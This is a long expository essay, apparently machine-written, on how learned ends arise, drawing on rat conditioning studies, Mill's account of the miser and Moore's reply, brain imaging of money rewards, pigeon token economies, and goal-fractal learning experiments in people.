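Now suppose that the rat gets sick on the food after the third pairing, and the food's value drops from 10 to −5. The rule changes the cue's value only when the cue appears. Because the cue is absent when the rat gets sick, its value stays at 4.88, which still reflects what the food was worth during the pairings. If the rat met the cue again and the spoiled food followed, the cue's value would fall to 4.88 + 0.2 × (−5 − 4.88), or about 2.9.

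A rat that instead valued the cue by thinking ahead to the food would assign the cue a value of −5 as soon as it had learned to dislike the food, and would leave the lever alone. Researchers call this kind of valuation model-based, because it uses a model of what leads to what, and they call the stored kind cached or model-free. In *On the origin of the reward function*, a review of how people and animals acquire their ends, Rigoli (2025) points out that rats use both kinds, while most mathematical models of conditioning cover only the stored kind. He adds that researchers have rarely tried these models on animals working for a cue.

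The same kind of learning can make a cue unpleasant. Rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a signal for electric shock. Signals that something is absent can also become attractive or unpleasant. Animals prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming, and pigeons avoid an option that adds a signal for no food to a signal for food. Rigoli suggests that all these cases depend on whether the cue signaled something better or worse than the animal expected. Nobody has yet shown that animals want the safety signal for itself and not just for the safety.

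### A tone two steps from food

If a light can acquire a value of its own, it might pass some of that value to another cue. Rescorla tested this by teaching rats that a light came before food, then playing a tone before the light without giving any food. The rats came to respond to the tone as well, which psychologists call second-order conditioning. He then devalued the food, for instance by letting the rats eat their fill or by making them ill. The rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* describes the same contrast in earlier work by Rescorla and Peter Holland.

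The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't explain how the tone gained any value. No food ever followed the tone, so R was 0 and the tone's value should have stayed at 0. *SSCC TD*, a paper on computer models of conditioning, explains that a related method called temporal difference learning avoids this problem because it learns from the difference between one prediction and the next. In the simplest version, a light worth 4.88 acts as a reward when it follows the tone, so the tone's value rises from 0 to 0.2 × 4.88, or about 0.98, on the first trial.

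The response to the light is harder to explain. Rats stopped responding to it once the food was worthless, yet rats in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment still pressed a lever for a cue just like it. Long training doesn't explain the difference, because Holland found that responses to a food signal still depend on the food's value after extended training. The results probably differ because the experiments measured different behaviours. Getting ready to eat when the light comes on is pointless if the food is disgusting, but a rat may still like to see the light. Rigoli concludes that the light is partly a means to food and partly an end, and that the tone is only an end.

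His conclusion about the tone goes beyond Rescorla's evidence. The review *Cortical Contributions to Higher-Order Conditioning* reports that when one cue comes after another, as here, the animal seems to link the earlier cue directly to the response. The tone would then trigger a movement, as a tap on the knee triggers a kick, without the rat having to value anything. A better test is whether rats will work to hear the tone.

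Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether rats would press levers to hear sounds linked to food. They first taught 15 rats that one sound came before sugar pellets, then played a new sound before that one. The rats pressed about equally for both sounds. Another 22 rats had the training in reverse order, hearing the two sounds paired before either was linked to sugar. These rats went to the food port when they heard the first sound of the pair, so they knew it meant food, but they pressed no more for it than for a control sound.

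This is hard to explain if rats work for cues only as a means to food. The rats in both groups could connect the earlier sound with sugar, but only those that had heard it before something they already valued would work for it. However, Sharpe and colleagues did not spoil the sugar. As Rigoli acknowledges, nobody has tested whether rats still work for a cue two steps from food once the food is worthless.

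### Sated rats that keep working for food

Even the value a rat puts on food depends partly on learning. In 1992 Bernard Balleine taught hungry rats to press a lever for food and then fed some of them until they were full. The full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones when the lever no longer gave food, but they stopped after a few trials when it did. They had only eaten this food when hungry, and they had to taste it on a full stomach before they stopped working for it. Balleine and his colleagues call this incentive learning.

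*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* describes a replication in which some rats ate the pellets while well fed, between training and the test. Only those rats pressed less when they were no longer hungry, and the size of the effect depended on how much training they had received. Burton and Balleine (2022) also report, in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, that rats that learned to press while well fed do not press more when they become hungry until they have eaten the food while hungry. Researchers have found similar effects with thirst, warmth and sex.

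Burton and Balleine include foods that have made rats ill among the cases in which rats must taste a food again before they work less for it. This raises a problem for the spoiling test, since the rats that kept pressing for the cue may not yet have known that they would dislike the food. But the rats in the experiment by Burke and colleagues seem to have known, because they were given the pellets over two or three sessions and ended up refusing them.

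Rats don't always have to taste something after their needs change before they act differently towards it. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a LessWrong post, contrasts Balleine's findings with an experiment in which salt-deprived rats acted as if they knew salt water would now be satisfying, although they had never drunk it in that state. Burton and Balleine argue that learned reactions to a cue change as soon as the animal's needs change, while deliberate work for an outcome changes only after the animal has experienced the outcome in its new state. This distinction may explain the different results.

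### Whether a stored value is an end

Rigoli uses these findings to explain where ends come from. He describes planning as combining beliefs and values. The beliefs, which he calls the transition function, concern what leads to what, for example that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with a probability of 0.9. The values, which he calls the reward function, give each outcome a number, such as 10 for the chocolate and 0 for opening the fridge. Opening the fridge is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, but only as a means to the chocolate. Any outcome with a nonzero reward is an end, though it can also be a means, as running is for someone who enjoys it and also wants to be healthy.

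On this account, a light, like the fridge, starts out as a means to food. Pairing it with food gives it a stored value, and when the rat later plans what to do, that value enters the reward function, making the light an end in itself. If the stored value is 4.88, pressing a lever that reliably turns on the light is worth 4.88 to the rat, even if it expects nothing to follow.

A critic could object that stored values are by definition not part of the reward function. A stored value began as an estimate of how much reward a cue would bring, so a rat that acts on it is using an outdated estimate of a means. Rigoli replies that this is too strict, because anyone who thinks an animal can learn new ends has to accept that an outcome can gain value in its own right. The spoiling experiments seem to be cases of this. This is a fair answer to an argument from definitions, since something that was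 first valued as a means can still be an end now, just as Marta can care about fairness today even if she once wanted to please her parents.

The critic's better argument is that the rats may not be planning at all. Burton and Balleine distinguish reward, which teaches an animal what an action brings, from reinforcement, which only makes the animal more likely to repeat a movement in the same setting. The light could work by reinforcement, with each flash strengthening the movement that came before it, so that the rat would press more and more without ever having the light as a goal. The light's value would still be independent of the food, but the light would not be an end in Rigoli's sense. The spoiling experiments don't rule this out. To test it, researchers could teach rats to press for the light, remove the light's value somewhere away from the lever, and see whether the rats press less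 when they next have the chance, before they have seen what pressing now brings.

The experiments also don't settle whether the rats want anything besides pleasure. Burke and colleagues describe the value the cue keeps after the food is spoiled as a general feeling that the food used to produce and that the cue now produces by itself. If they are right, a hedonist can say that the rat presses the lever to feel good. The spoiling test distinguishes wanting the cue from wanting the food, but not from wanting the pleasure the cue brings. Rigoli deliberately leaves pleasure aside. He asks what animals are motivated to get, and notes that wanting can occur without liking, as it does in advanced addiction.

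Rigoli also asks why evolution would produce animals that care about signals, when only things like food and safety help them survive. He answers that planning takes a lot of computation. An animal with ten options at each step would have to compare a million sequences to look six steps ahead. His own example is chess, where nobody can examine every line of play, and he thinks hunting was probably no simpler for our ancestors. It is much easier to aim for something that usually leads to reward, such as money, and ignore the rest. Computer scientists similarly break up hard problems by giving a program subgoals.

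The comparison with subgoals is only partly convincing. A chess player who is trying to win the queen will drop that goal on seeing a checkmate, whereas the rats kept working for a cue whose food they would refuse. An animal would waste less effort if it stopped valuing a cue as soon as that value was out of date. But it would then have to keep checking what each cue leads to, and valuing the cue itself is supposed to save that work. So the explanation is plausible, but the rat experiments do not test it.

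### When the food stops coming

A cue can keep its value when its food is spoiled, but it loses its effect on behaviour if it keeps appearing without any food. This is called extinction, and the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts it. With the reward R at 0, a cue worth 4.88 drops to 3.90, then 3.12, then 2.50. The outcomes differ because the rat repeatedly meets the cue without food during extinction, but doesn't meet the cue at all while the food is being spoiled.

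Every lever test is also an extinction test, since the rat keeps seeing the cue without getting food. The cue's value can't disappear very quickly, though. In the second experiment by Burke and colleagues, the undamaged rats' preference for the food cue grew over three days of testing, presumably because they were still learning which action produced the cue.

A person can want something for itself and later stop wanting it, as when they tire of a favourite song, so extinction probably doesn't show that the cue was only a means. But extinction does suggest that a learned end of this kind needs some support from the rewards it came from, even if it can persist after their value changes.

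An extinguished value seems not to disappear entirely. After an animal stops responding to a cue in one chamber, the response often returns in another chamber or after some time. The Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain this, because it assigns each cue a single value, which has fallen almost to zero. Rigoli thinks learned ends may return in the same way, but nobody has tested this. He also describes experiments in which rats learned that a light meant a shock and that a tone meant the light. Researchers then showed the light without the shock until the rats stopped reacting to it. The rats still reacted to the tone, so a learned fear can survive the loss of the fear it grew out of.

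Rigoli cites research showing that most people form their ethical values by the end of adolescence and largely keep them. He thinks this suggests that learned ends arise early in life and then resist change. This evidence is weak, because adults usually go on living among people who approve of their values, so those values have seldom gone without support.

### From lights to traditions

Many human ends, such as justice or generosity, cannot be seen or heard the way an animal sees a light or hears a tone. B. F. Skinner suggested that cues such as praise and good grades become especially powerful when they come with several kinds of reward. But these cues are still things a child can see or hear, and experiments have given his idea modest support at best.

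Rigoli offers a guess about how people get from concrete ends to abstract ones. A person might grow up winning approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents. Rigoli treats the desire for social contact as innate, since very young children in every culture studied seek to bond with adults. Approval can therefore act as a reward, as food does for the rats, and each of the three activities can become an end. At some point the person's brain identifies what the three have in common, which is "respecting tradition". From then on the person wants to respect tradition even in new situations. Rigoli says this account is speculative and untested.

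The three activities are all traditional, but they also all please the person's parents and win the neighbours' approval. Someone who settled on "winning approval" as the common feature would have acquired no new end, only a better idea of how to get something they already wanted. Rigoli's account doesn't explain why someone would settle on tradition instead. We could tell the two possibilities apart if the person came to despise the people whose approval they used to enjoy, or moved to a place where nobody cared about the old customs. Someone who still kept the customs there, alone and unpraised, would be doing something like what the rats did when they pressed for a cue after the sugar it signalled had made them sick.

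## The miser: money and virtue wanted for their own sake

A miser behaves much like those rats. He keeps collecting money after he has lost interest in most of what it could buy. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill explained how people come to want money this way. He needed an explanation because he held that people want only happiness.

### How money becomes an end

Mill wanted to show that happiness is the only thing worth wanting for itself. He admitted that nobody can strictly prove a claim about ultimate ends. He thought the only possible evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, just as the only evidence that a sound is audible is that people hear it. The comparison is poor, because "audible" means that people can hear something, while "desirable" means that they would be right to want it. But Mill relies on it to argue that happiness is a good because everyone desires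 their own happiness. To show that happiness is the only good, he also has to show that people never desire anything else.

Mill grants that people desire virtue, and that many want money for itself. He argues that both desires grow out of the desire for pleasure by association. Money starts out no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it only for what it buys. Because it helps them get so many other things, they come to want it for itself. As signs of this change, Mill notes that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and that it can keep growing while the desires money used to serve fade. He thinks the love of power and fame develops in much the same way, though these also seem to give some pleasure from the start.

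Virtue can become an end in the same way. In Mill's view, nobody is born wanting to be honest. A child finds that honesty brings her pleasure and especially protects her from pain, and in time she may want to be honest even when it gains her nothing. Mill thinks people's minds are in the right state only when they love virtue for its own sake, and he does not regard this change as a confusion.

After describing how these desires begin, Mill adds that when people want money or virtue for itself, it has become part of their happiness and is no longer just a means to it. On a seaside holiday, the train journey is a means to the holiday, while swimming is part of it. Mill thinks of music and health as parts of happiness in this sense, and says that to desire a part is to desire happiness. So the miser still desires only happiness, but his happiness now includes having money.

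### Moore's objection

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness "contemptible nonsense". Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin is neither. Moore asks whether Mill thinks the coins are in his mind, as part of his pleasant feelings. If we can't tell coins from feelings, Moore says, we can't tell any two things apart, even a cab-horse and St Paul's Cathedral.

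Mill seems committed to three claims that cannot all be true:

- People desire nothing for itself except pleasure and the absence of pain.
- Some people desire money for itself.
- Money is neither pleasure nor the absence of pain.

Moore accuses Mill of hiding the conflict by treating a means to happiness as a part of happiness, although Mill's hedonism depends on keeping means and ends apart. Moore thinks Mill confused two senses of "end", what people desire and what is desirable. Mill believed that money was desirable only as a means, but he had to admit that some people desire it as an end. Because he didn't distinguish the two senses, he had to blur the line between means and ends.

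### A reply on Mill's behalf

Mill's chapter contains a better answer than Moore allows. Mill writes that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because being conscious of having it is a pleasure or being conscious of lacking it is a pain. If the same is true of money, the miser's pleasant awareness of owning the coins is part of his happiness, and that awareness, unlike the coins, is in his mind. This reading also explains what changed when he became a miser, since he began to take pleasure in having money rather than in the meals and coats it bought.

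But the reply weakens the claim that he desires money for itself. If he ultimately wants the pleasant awareness, then the coins are a means to it, and "for its own sake" only means "not for the sake of buying things". If a thief empties the chest and the miser never finds out, he still has the pleasant awareness, or at least a feeling just like it, so on this reading he has lost nothing he ultimately wanted. Most misers would disagree. Marta would likewise think she had lost something she ultimately wanted if the lawyers she paid for kept the money, did nothing for the strangers and sent her cheerful letters.

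In another passage, which suggests a different reply, Mill claims that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same mental state under two names. On this view, the miser wants the coins themselves and enjoys thinking about them. This answers Moore but gives up most of psychological hedonism, because Marta could want justice for strangers just as sincerely, provided she found the thought of it pleasant.

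The passage also creates a problem for Mill's method. He says that only careful observation of ourselves and others can settle whether people desire anything except pleasure. But if desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one state, no observation could show one without the other. Mill also has to explain why the thought of coins is pleasant. He would point to association, but Joseph Butler had argued in the eighteenth century that people enjoy getting a thing because they already want it.

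Moore is right that Mill cannot keep all three claims, but his objection leaves Mill's account of how people come to want money untouched.

### Motives that outlive their purpose

Mill allows that people often act without any thought of pleasure. A person of settled virtue, he says, sticks to her purposes even when they bring her less pleasure than they once did, or more pain than pleasure. He explains this by distinguishing will from desire. The will to do something grows out of desire, but it can become a habit, and a person may then desire a thing only because she is used to willing it. Mill values such habits because they make people reliable, but he does not think them good in themselves.

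In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport argued that independence of this kind is common among adult motives. He called it functional autonomy, meaning that a motive can grow out of an earlier need and then continue without it. In his view, the earlier need explains how the motive began, but not why the person has it today. His examples include a former sailor who longs for the sea although he no longer earns his living there, a craftsman who works carefully even when neither his pay nor his reputation depends on it, and the miser.

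Allport's idea goes further than Mill's point about habit. A habit makes people repeat what they have done before, while a motive can also make them look for new ways to reach the same end. If the sailor can't find a ship that will take him and teaches himself to build a boat, habit is a poor explanation, as it was for the rats with their new lever.

However, functional autonomy is more a description than an explanation, because it doesn't account for why one person becomes a miser after handling money for fifty years while most people do not. We also can't easily be sure that the original need has gone. An old man with a full chest may be afraid of falling ill or of depending on his children, and money helps with both. His money also still has value, whereas the food had become worthless to the rats. A miser who kept hoarding banknotes after learning that nobody would accept them any more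 would be much better evidence.

### Money in the brain

Brain imaging offers another way to compare money with innate incentives. *Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (2013) combined 87 studies in which a total of 1,452 people received money, food or erotic rewards. All three engaged a common network that included the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which researchers associate with reward. Food and erotic rewards produced stronger responses in the anterior insula than money did. Only money engaged the very front of the orbitofrontal cortex, which the paper interprets as support for the idea that more recently evolved regions represent abstract rewards.

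This overlap shows that money is rewarding, but not that people want it for its own sake. Someone who wanted money only to buy dinner would also be pleased to get it, and the same network would presumably respond.

Researchers have found differences between money and innate incentives too, but they are no easier to interpret. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, a drug that blocks the brain's opioids reduced the response to erotic pictures in several reward regions but had no significant effect on the response to winning money. Since opioids seem to be involved in liking, money may please people less directly than sex or sugar. But finding a significant effect for one reward and not for the other does not establish that the two effects differ. In *Differences in Discounting Behavior and Brain Responses for Food and Money Reward*, 28 people discounted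 delayed food more steeply than delayed money. We would expect this if money were only a means, because people can save it for later needs, while a snack is most useful when they are hungry.

*The medial prefrontal cortex exhibits money illusion* (Weber, Rangel and colleagues, 2009) reports a more relevant experiment, in which participants won larger sums of money in one condition than in the other but could buy the same things in both. Parts of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a reward region, responded more to the larger sums. If people valued money only for its buying power, the response should have been equal. The effect was also related to how far sums of money misled people when they judged economic transactions, a mistake that economists call money illusion.

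Yu and Huang (2013), in *A Nickel Ain't Worth a Dime Anymore*, found a brain signal that did follow buying power. Nineteen people won or lost money by choosing between landscape photographs, and could spend their winnings only on goods from a catalogue. Two catalogues listed the same 40 items, one at low prices and one at high prices. Afterwards, participants rated the pleasantness of winning the larger sum at high prices at 8.16 out of 10 on average, and of winning the smaller sum at low prices at 5.79. But an electrical brain signal that peaks about a quarter of a second after people learn the outcome differed with the price level and showed no sign of money illusion.

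The ratings may exaggerate the illusion. Yu and Huang treat ¥20 at expensive prices as equal to ¥10 at cheap prices, which would be correct if the expensive prices were twice as high, but they describe the expensive prices as only 50 per cent higher. If so, ¥20 at expensive prices would buy as much as about ¥13.33 (20 ÷ 1.5) at cheap prices, and people had good reason to prefer it to ¥10. The description may be the only mistake, since the prizes ranged from exactly twice the lowest cheap price to exactly twice the highest.

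If money illusion is real, it fits Mill's account quite well. People learn from a lifetime of experience that larger sums buy more, so a large number could have acquired a value of its own, like the light that signalled food. But they may instead be relying on that lesson as a rule of thumb and forgetting to adjust for prices. In that case they would still want money only for what it buys.

The devaluation test would be more decisive, but the results for money conflict. *Reward, motivation and brain imaging in human healthy participants*, a 2023 review, reports that devaluation affects people's motivation for food but not for money, and discusses a study with chocolate milk and money. But making one food less attractive gives people little reason to want less money, since money buys so much else. *The reward positivity is insensitive to reinforcer devaluation*, a 2025 paper, cites work by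 Allman and colleagues that found robust devaluation effects for money. How much people value money therefore seems to depend at least partly on what they can do with it.

### Pigeons with tokens for food and water

People may become misers about money rather than bus tickets because money buys almost anything. Mill thought people love power and fame so intensely because these help them get nearly everything else they want, and so become associated with all of it. Skinner's idea that a signal paired with several rewards becomes especially strong is a more testable version of this explanation.

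DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues tested it in *Generalized conditioned reinforcement with pigeons in a token economy* (2014). They let six pigeons earn green tokens to exchange for food, red tokens for water and white tokens for either. As tokens required more pecks, the birds cut back somewhat less on white tokens than on the others, especially when they were hungry. When only the food tokens required more pecks, the birds earned white ones instead. These results mildly support Skinner.

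A second study with six pigeons was less favourable. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' demand and preference for specific and generalized conditioned reinforcers*, varied the number of pecks required for one token much more widely, up to 1,500. As the requirement rose, the birds' demand fell least for food tokens, more for white tokens and most for water tokens. When the birds could choose between two colours that required the same number of pecks, they preferred food tokens to white ones and white ones to water tokens. White tokens ranked first only when each colour was available on its own at the lowest requirement.

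The comparison was not entirely fair to the white tokens. Exchanging one took an extra peck, and when the researchers tested white tokens on their own, the birds depended on the sessions for both food and water. With food or water tokens, they had to earn only one of the two. When the alternative was a food token, the birds mostly exchanged white tokens for water, and when it was a water token, mostly for food. This suggests that a white token was worth about as much as whatever the pigeon currently needed from it, as we would expect if it were a means. Neither study tested whether pigeons would go on earning tokens that they could not exchange for anything.

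Rigoli has proposed that the number of situations in which a signal leads to reward matters more than the number of different rewards. On this view, money should become more valuable to someone who spends it at several markets than to someone who spends it at only one. Nobody has tested this systematically. The usefulness of money plausibly makes people love it for itself, but the evidence is still weak.

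### Pleasure as a teacher

Mill says that money and virtue become ends because people associate them with pleasure. He then concludes that pleasure is what people want when they want money or virtue. This doesn't follow, because someone can come to want a thing by associating it with pleasure and still want the thing itself rather than the pleasure.

Castelfranchi (2016), in *In search of a principled theory of the 'value' of knowledge*, argues that people usually learn from pleasure what to pursue. When an outcome feels good, even by accident, a person learns to pursue it in future, but the pleasure is normally not her goal. Castelfranchi allows that some people do act for pleasure, but he regards them as a special case. He also points out that many goals, such as turning off a light, bring no particular pleasure when achieved.

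The rats' learning rule uses the reward to explain how the light got its value, but the rat need not be thinking of the reward when it presses the lever. Similarly, Marta's pleasure in her parents' praise could have taught her to care about fairness, although what she wants now is for other people to get their share.

Castelfranchi's account is a theoretical model, not an experimental result. A hedonist can reply that pleasure may teach us to want something and also become what we want. A person who discovers that being fair feels good might start being fair for that feeling. But Mill would need separate evidence that this happens with every adult want.

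### Whether the origin of a value matters

Castelfranchi also distinguishes two sources of a goal's value. Some of it is calculated, as when Marta takes the train because it is cheaper than driving, and she can defend that choice with reasons. The rest comes from emotions that earlier experiences have attached to the goal, and he calls this felt value "not really justifiable". If Marta's concern for fairness rests on such feelings, we can ask whether learning this should make her give it up.

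One argument for giving up her concern for fairness is that if her parents had praised her for winning instead of sharing, she might now value winning just as much and feel just as sure that it matters. Her certainty therefore seems to be poor evidence that fairness is worth caring about. This doesn't show that fairness is worthless, but it greatly weakens her case for fairness if her certainty was all she had to support it.

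Someone could defend Marta's concern for fairness by pointing out that people often learn true things for irrelevant reasons. A child who learned her multiplication tables for sweets has no reason to doubt that 7 × 8 = 56. But the comparison is only partly reassuring, because the child can check the answer by counting, while Mill says that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way. It will reassure Marta only if she can find a reason to value fairness beyond her feelings about it.

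The defender can also reply that innate wants face the same objection. Natural selection presumably made sugar pleasant because eating it helped our ancestors survive, whether or not sweetness is worth having for itself. If an origin in reward discredits Marta's love of fairness, an origin in natural selection should discredit her love of sweetness too. She could not then drop her acquired values and treat her innate ones as sounder. A sceptic might accept this and doubt all her values, but most people would take it as a reason to doubt the argument instead.

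Mill judges acquired wants by their effects on the general happiness. He approves of the love of money, power and fame until it does more harm than good. He wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as possible, because nothing else makes a person such a blessing to others. Both kinds of love arise in the same way, so their origin can't distinguish them. Mill's standard will not satisfy anyone who doubts that happiness is the only good, but other standards could be used in the same way.

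Knowing how a want arose can still be useful. Someone who learned to value a thing because it brought rewards can ask whether it still does. Honesty probably does, because other people still need to be able to trust her. A man who learned to save when he was poor and is now rich and 85 has more reason to reconsider. But if he knows the money will never be of any use to him and just likes having it, he has made no mistake about the facts. He might still have good reason to spend it, because he would enjoy a warmer house or because his grandchildren need the money more than he does, but neither reason depends on how he came to love money.

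## People who learn from pictures they were told to want

Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, studied how people come to count an arbitrary outcome as a success. Students at the University of California, Berkeley, could treat a picture as a reward a few seconds after reading that it was their goal, whereas a miser presumably uses money for years before he loves it for itself. The pictures were fractals, intricate computer-generated patterns that the students could not exchange for anything.

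### A fractal labelled "Goal"

The students did the task online for course credit. Each trial began with two fractals on the screen for 1.8 seconds, one labelled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". Then an unrelated image appeared, and the student had 1.5 seconds to press one of three keys. Each image had one correct key, which the student could find only by trial and error. The correct key always brought up the goal fractal, and a wrong key brought up the nongoal fractal. The student was then supposed to press a separate key to "collect" the goal fractal, or do nothing if the nongoal fractal had appeared. The researchers used this response to check whether the student had recognised the goal.

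Each block of trials used six images, each shown 12 times. In some blocks, the messages "+1" and "+0" replaced the fractals. People already know that a point is good, but a student who forgot which fractal was the goal could learn nothing from seeing either one.

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*. They changed the goal from trial to trial so that no fractal could gradually build up value. People still learned from the fractals, though less well than from points, and the fractals also produced reward-like signals in the brain's dopamine circuits.

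To find out why, Molinaro and Collins gave 90 students a new pair of fractals on every trial (*Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems for goal achievement*, 2023). The students pressed the correct key 79 per cent of the time when learning from points and 65 per cent when learning from fractals. Guessing would have given 33 per cent. Another 93 students had the same pair of fractals throughout, and they scored 79 per cent with points and 76 per cent with fractals. Students in both groups nearly always recognised the goal, so forgetting it explains little of the difference. A fixed goal might help because there is less to keep in mind, or because the fractal becomes more attractive.

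### More goals, worse learning

In Experiment 1 of the 2026 paper, 54 students each did two blocks with points and four with fractals. The fractal blocks used one, two, three or four different pairs. Students learned better from points than from even a single pair of fractals, by between 3 and 10 percentage points, and learned worse as the number of pairs grew.

The effect of the extra pairs is surprising because the screen showed the current goal at the start of every trial. Students never had to remember more than one goal at a time, so the other pairs in the block should not have mattered if they followed the label. Molinaro and Collins infer that students were trying to keep track of all the goals in the block. But the effect could also arise because, with extra pairs, each fractal appeared less often and students had more fractals to mix up.

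Experiment 2, with 51 students, removed these differences. Coloured shapes replaced the fractals, and every fractal-style block had four goal figures and four others. In some blocks one feature identified the goals, for instance when only the goals were filled in. In the rest, students had to consider shape, colour and filling together. For example, the goals might be a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle. Knowing that a figure is filled and orange doesn't show whether it is a goal, because the filled orange diamond is a goal and the filled orange circle is not.

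The students learned the correct keys better when the goals followed a simple rule, by 3 to 13 percentage points, even though nobody told them to look for one. Both kinds of block had the same number of goals, and the goals appeared equally often in both.

Students were also worse at recognising the goals when there was no simple rule, so they may have learned less only because they misread more of their feedback. Molinaro and Collins checked this by accounting for whether a student had misidentified the outcome the last time the same image came up, and the advantage of the simple rule remained. This check is fairly convincing, although it can't rule out that students who recognised a goal only after some doubt learned less from it. But that possibility is close to what Molinaro and Collins themselves propose.

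### From working memory to a rule

In Molinaro and Collins's proposal, the student at first holds the goal in working memory, the small store of information a person can keep in mind at once, and compares each outcome with it. This takes up capacity she needs to learn which key goes with which image. If the goals have something in common, she can replace them with a short rule, such as "filled figures are good". With practice the rule moves into long-term memory, and she can recognise a success without effort. They compare her to a chess beginner who memorises particular winning positions and later learns to control the centre of the board.

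Their mathematical model of the students is close to the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it assigns values to keys instead of lights. A success counts as a reward of 1, whether it is a point or a fractal, and each key's value starts at 1/3. With a learning rate of 0.3, one success raises a key's value to 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3, or about 0.53, while a rate of 0.2 raises it only to about 0.47. The model fitted the students' choices best when its learning rate differed between kinds of block. The students seem to have learned less from each success when the goals were harder to evaluate, and not just to have pressed keys more carelessly.

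How quickly students collected their goals also fits the proposal. In Experiment 2 they took an average of 422 milliseconds in the early blocks and 316 in the later ones, and they improved more when the goals followed a simple rule. Students who collected goals faster in one kind of block than in another also tended to learn better in the faster kind. However, Molinaro and Collins acknowledge that better learning could have caused the speed, because a student who expects to be right can get ready to press.

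Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. In one, showing the goals more often did not improve learning when there were too many to hold in mind, so repetition alone is not enough. In the other, some fractals were the goal on one trial and the nongoal on another, and this made learning worse even though the number and frequency of goals stayed the same. A fractal's earlier labels should not have mattered if each new label set its value from scratch.

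Molinaro and Collins have not modelled how people find the rule or how it gets into long-term memory. So although the experiments support the claim that simple, consistent goals become easier to learn from, they give weaker support to any particular account of how this happens.

The proposal may also apply to the miser. Molinaro and Collins connect it to value capture, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for the way people drift from rich values towards simple measures of them. A bank balance is a simple rule for judging whether life is going well, and someone who relies on it for long enough may stop checking it against anything else. But this goes beyond the experiments, because their simple rule picked out the goals perfectly, while a bank balance leaves out most of what money was supposed to be for.

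### Whether the students wanted the fractal

On a purely associative account, people come to value a picture or a sound only through its pairings with a reward, as the rats came to value the light. *Secondary reinforcement in infants* (1972) describes a case that fits this account. When ten-month-old babies touched a target, they got cereal and heard a tone. A different tone then played for 23 seconds, when they could get no more cereal. Later, the babies had two new targets that produced only tones, and they touched the one that played the cereal tone more often. They may have partly been avoiding the other tone, which had meant waiting, but past pairings with cereal could explain that too.

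The fractals had never been paired with food or comfort. Students still learned from them, even when the goal changed on every trial and they had no chance to learn a fractal's value by experience. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people have a third class of rewards, which get their value from the person's current goal rather than being innate or built up by association.

A defender of the associative account can reply that the students were used to doing what they were asked, even though the fractal was new to them. They had spent years in classrooms where adults praised them for following instructions and getting answers right. Rigoli makes a similar point about instructions in general. People may pursue what they are told to pursue as a means to social approval, and no experiment has yet shown that an instruction alone makes someone want a neutral thing for itself. The students would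 then want the goal fractal the way pupils want a tick in an exercise book, because it means they got the answer right.

With this reply, the associative account can explain why the students cared about success, but not how a picture they had never seen could immediately stand for it. Under the pairing rule, a new picture would start with no value, so the students must have used their understanding of the word "goal" to give the picture its role. Their learning may therefore depend on old rewards without the picture having been paired with any of them.

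As with money, the brain signals do not show whether the fractal was an end. Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021), in *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, asked 30 volunteers to imagine that they had crashed on a desert island. The volunteers chose between objects such as a wooden chair and a metal chair, sometimes for lighting a fire and sometimes for anchoring a boat. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, one of the reward regions that respond to money, tracked how useful the chosen object was for the current purpose, but not its price or its usefulness for the other purpose. A wooden chair chosen for lighting a fire is only a means, so reward regions evidently respond to means too.

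The students' own ratings are slightly better evidence. Those who had the same two fractals throughout rated how much they liked each on a scale from 1 to 5. Before the instructions they liked both about equally, and by the end they liked the goal fractal 0.65 points more. But by then they had done more than 230 trials with it, and had seen it paired with success often enough that ordinary association could explain the liking. Nobody tested whether they would make any effort to see the fractal once the task was over.

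People may find success itself rewarding. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed data from 800 people who had learned to choose between pairs of symbols. In some pairs, the better symbol gave 10 points three times out of four, and the worse symbol gave 10 points one time out of four. Other pairs had the same odds but paid only 1 point. Later the participants chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They took the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time.

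Molinaro and Collins explain this by giving each outcome a value of ω × success + (1 − ω) × points, where success is 1 if the person got the best result available and 0 otherwise. Their average estimate of ω was 0.56. To see what this implies, suppose that 10 points count as 1 and a single point as 0.1:

- The worse symbol from the 10-point pair is worth 0.25 × (0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 1) = 0.25.
- The better symbol from the 1-point pair is worth 0.75 × (0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.1), or about 0.45.

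The model therefore predicts that people will choose the symbol that had usually meant success, and most participants did. A rival model, in which people judge points relative to the best and worst results in each pair, predicts the same choice. Across the data set, the success model best described about 34 per cent of participants and the rival 19 per cent, so the evidence favours the success model but is not conclusive.

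A psychological hedonist could accept all of this and say that the students wanted the pleasant feeling of success. Students with a fixed goal did report that getting the goal fractal felt rewarding, rating it 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for points.

### How small the innate base could be

If the students worked for approval or success, those wants may be learned. If people are born caring only about bodily pleasure and pain, we need a long chain of associations to explain why a student tries to bring up a fractal. The fractal means success, success used to bring praise, and praise came from the people who fed her and kept her warm. The chain is much shorter if people are also born wanting approval or success.

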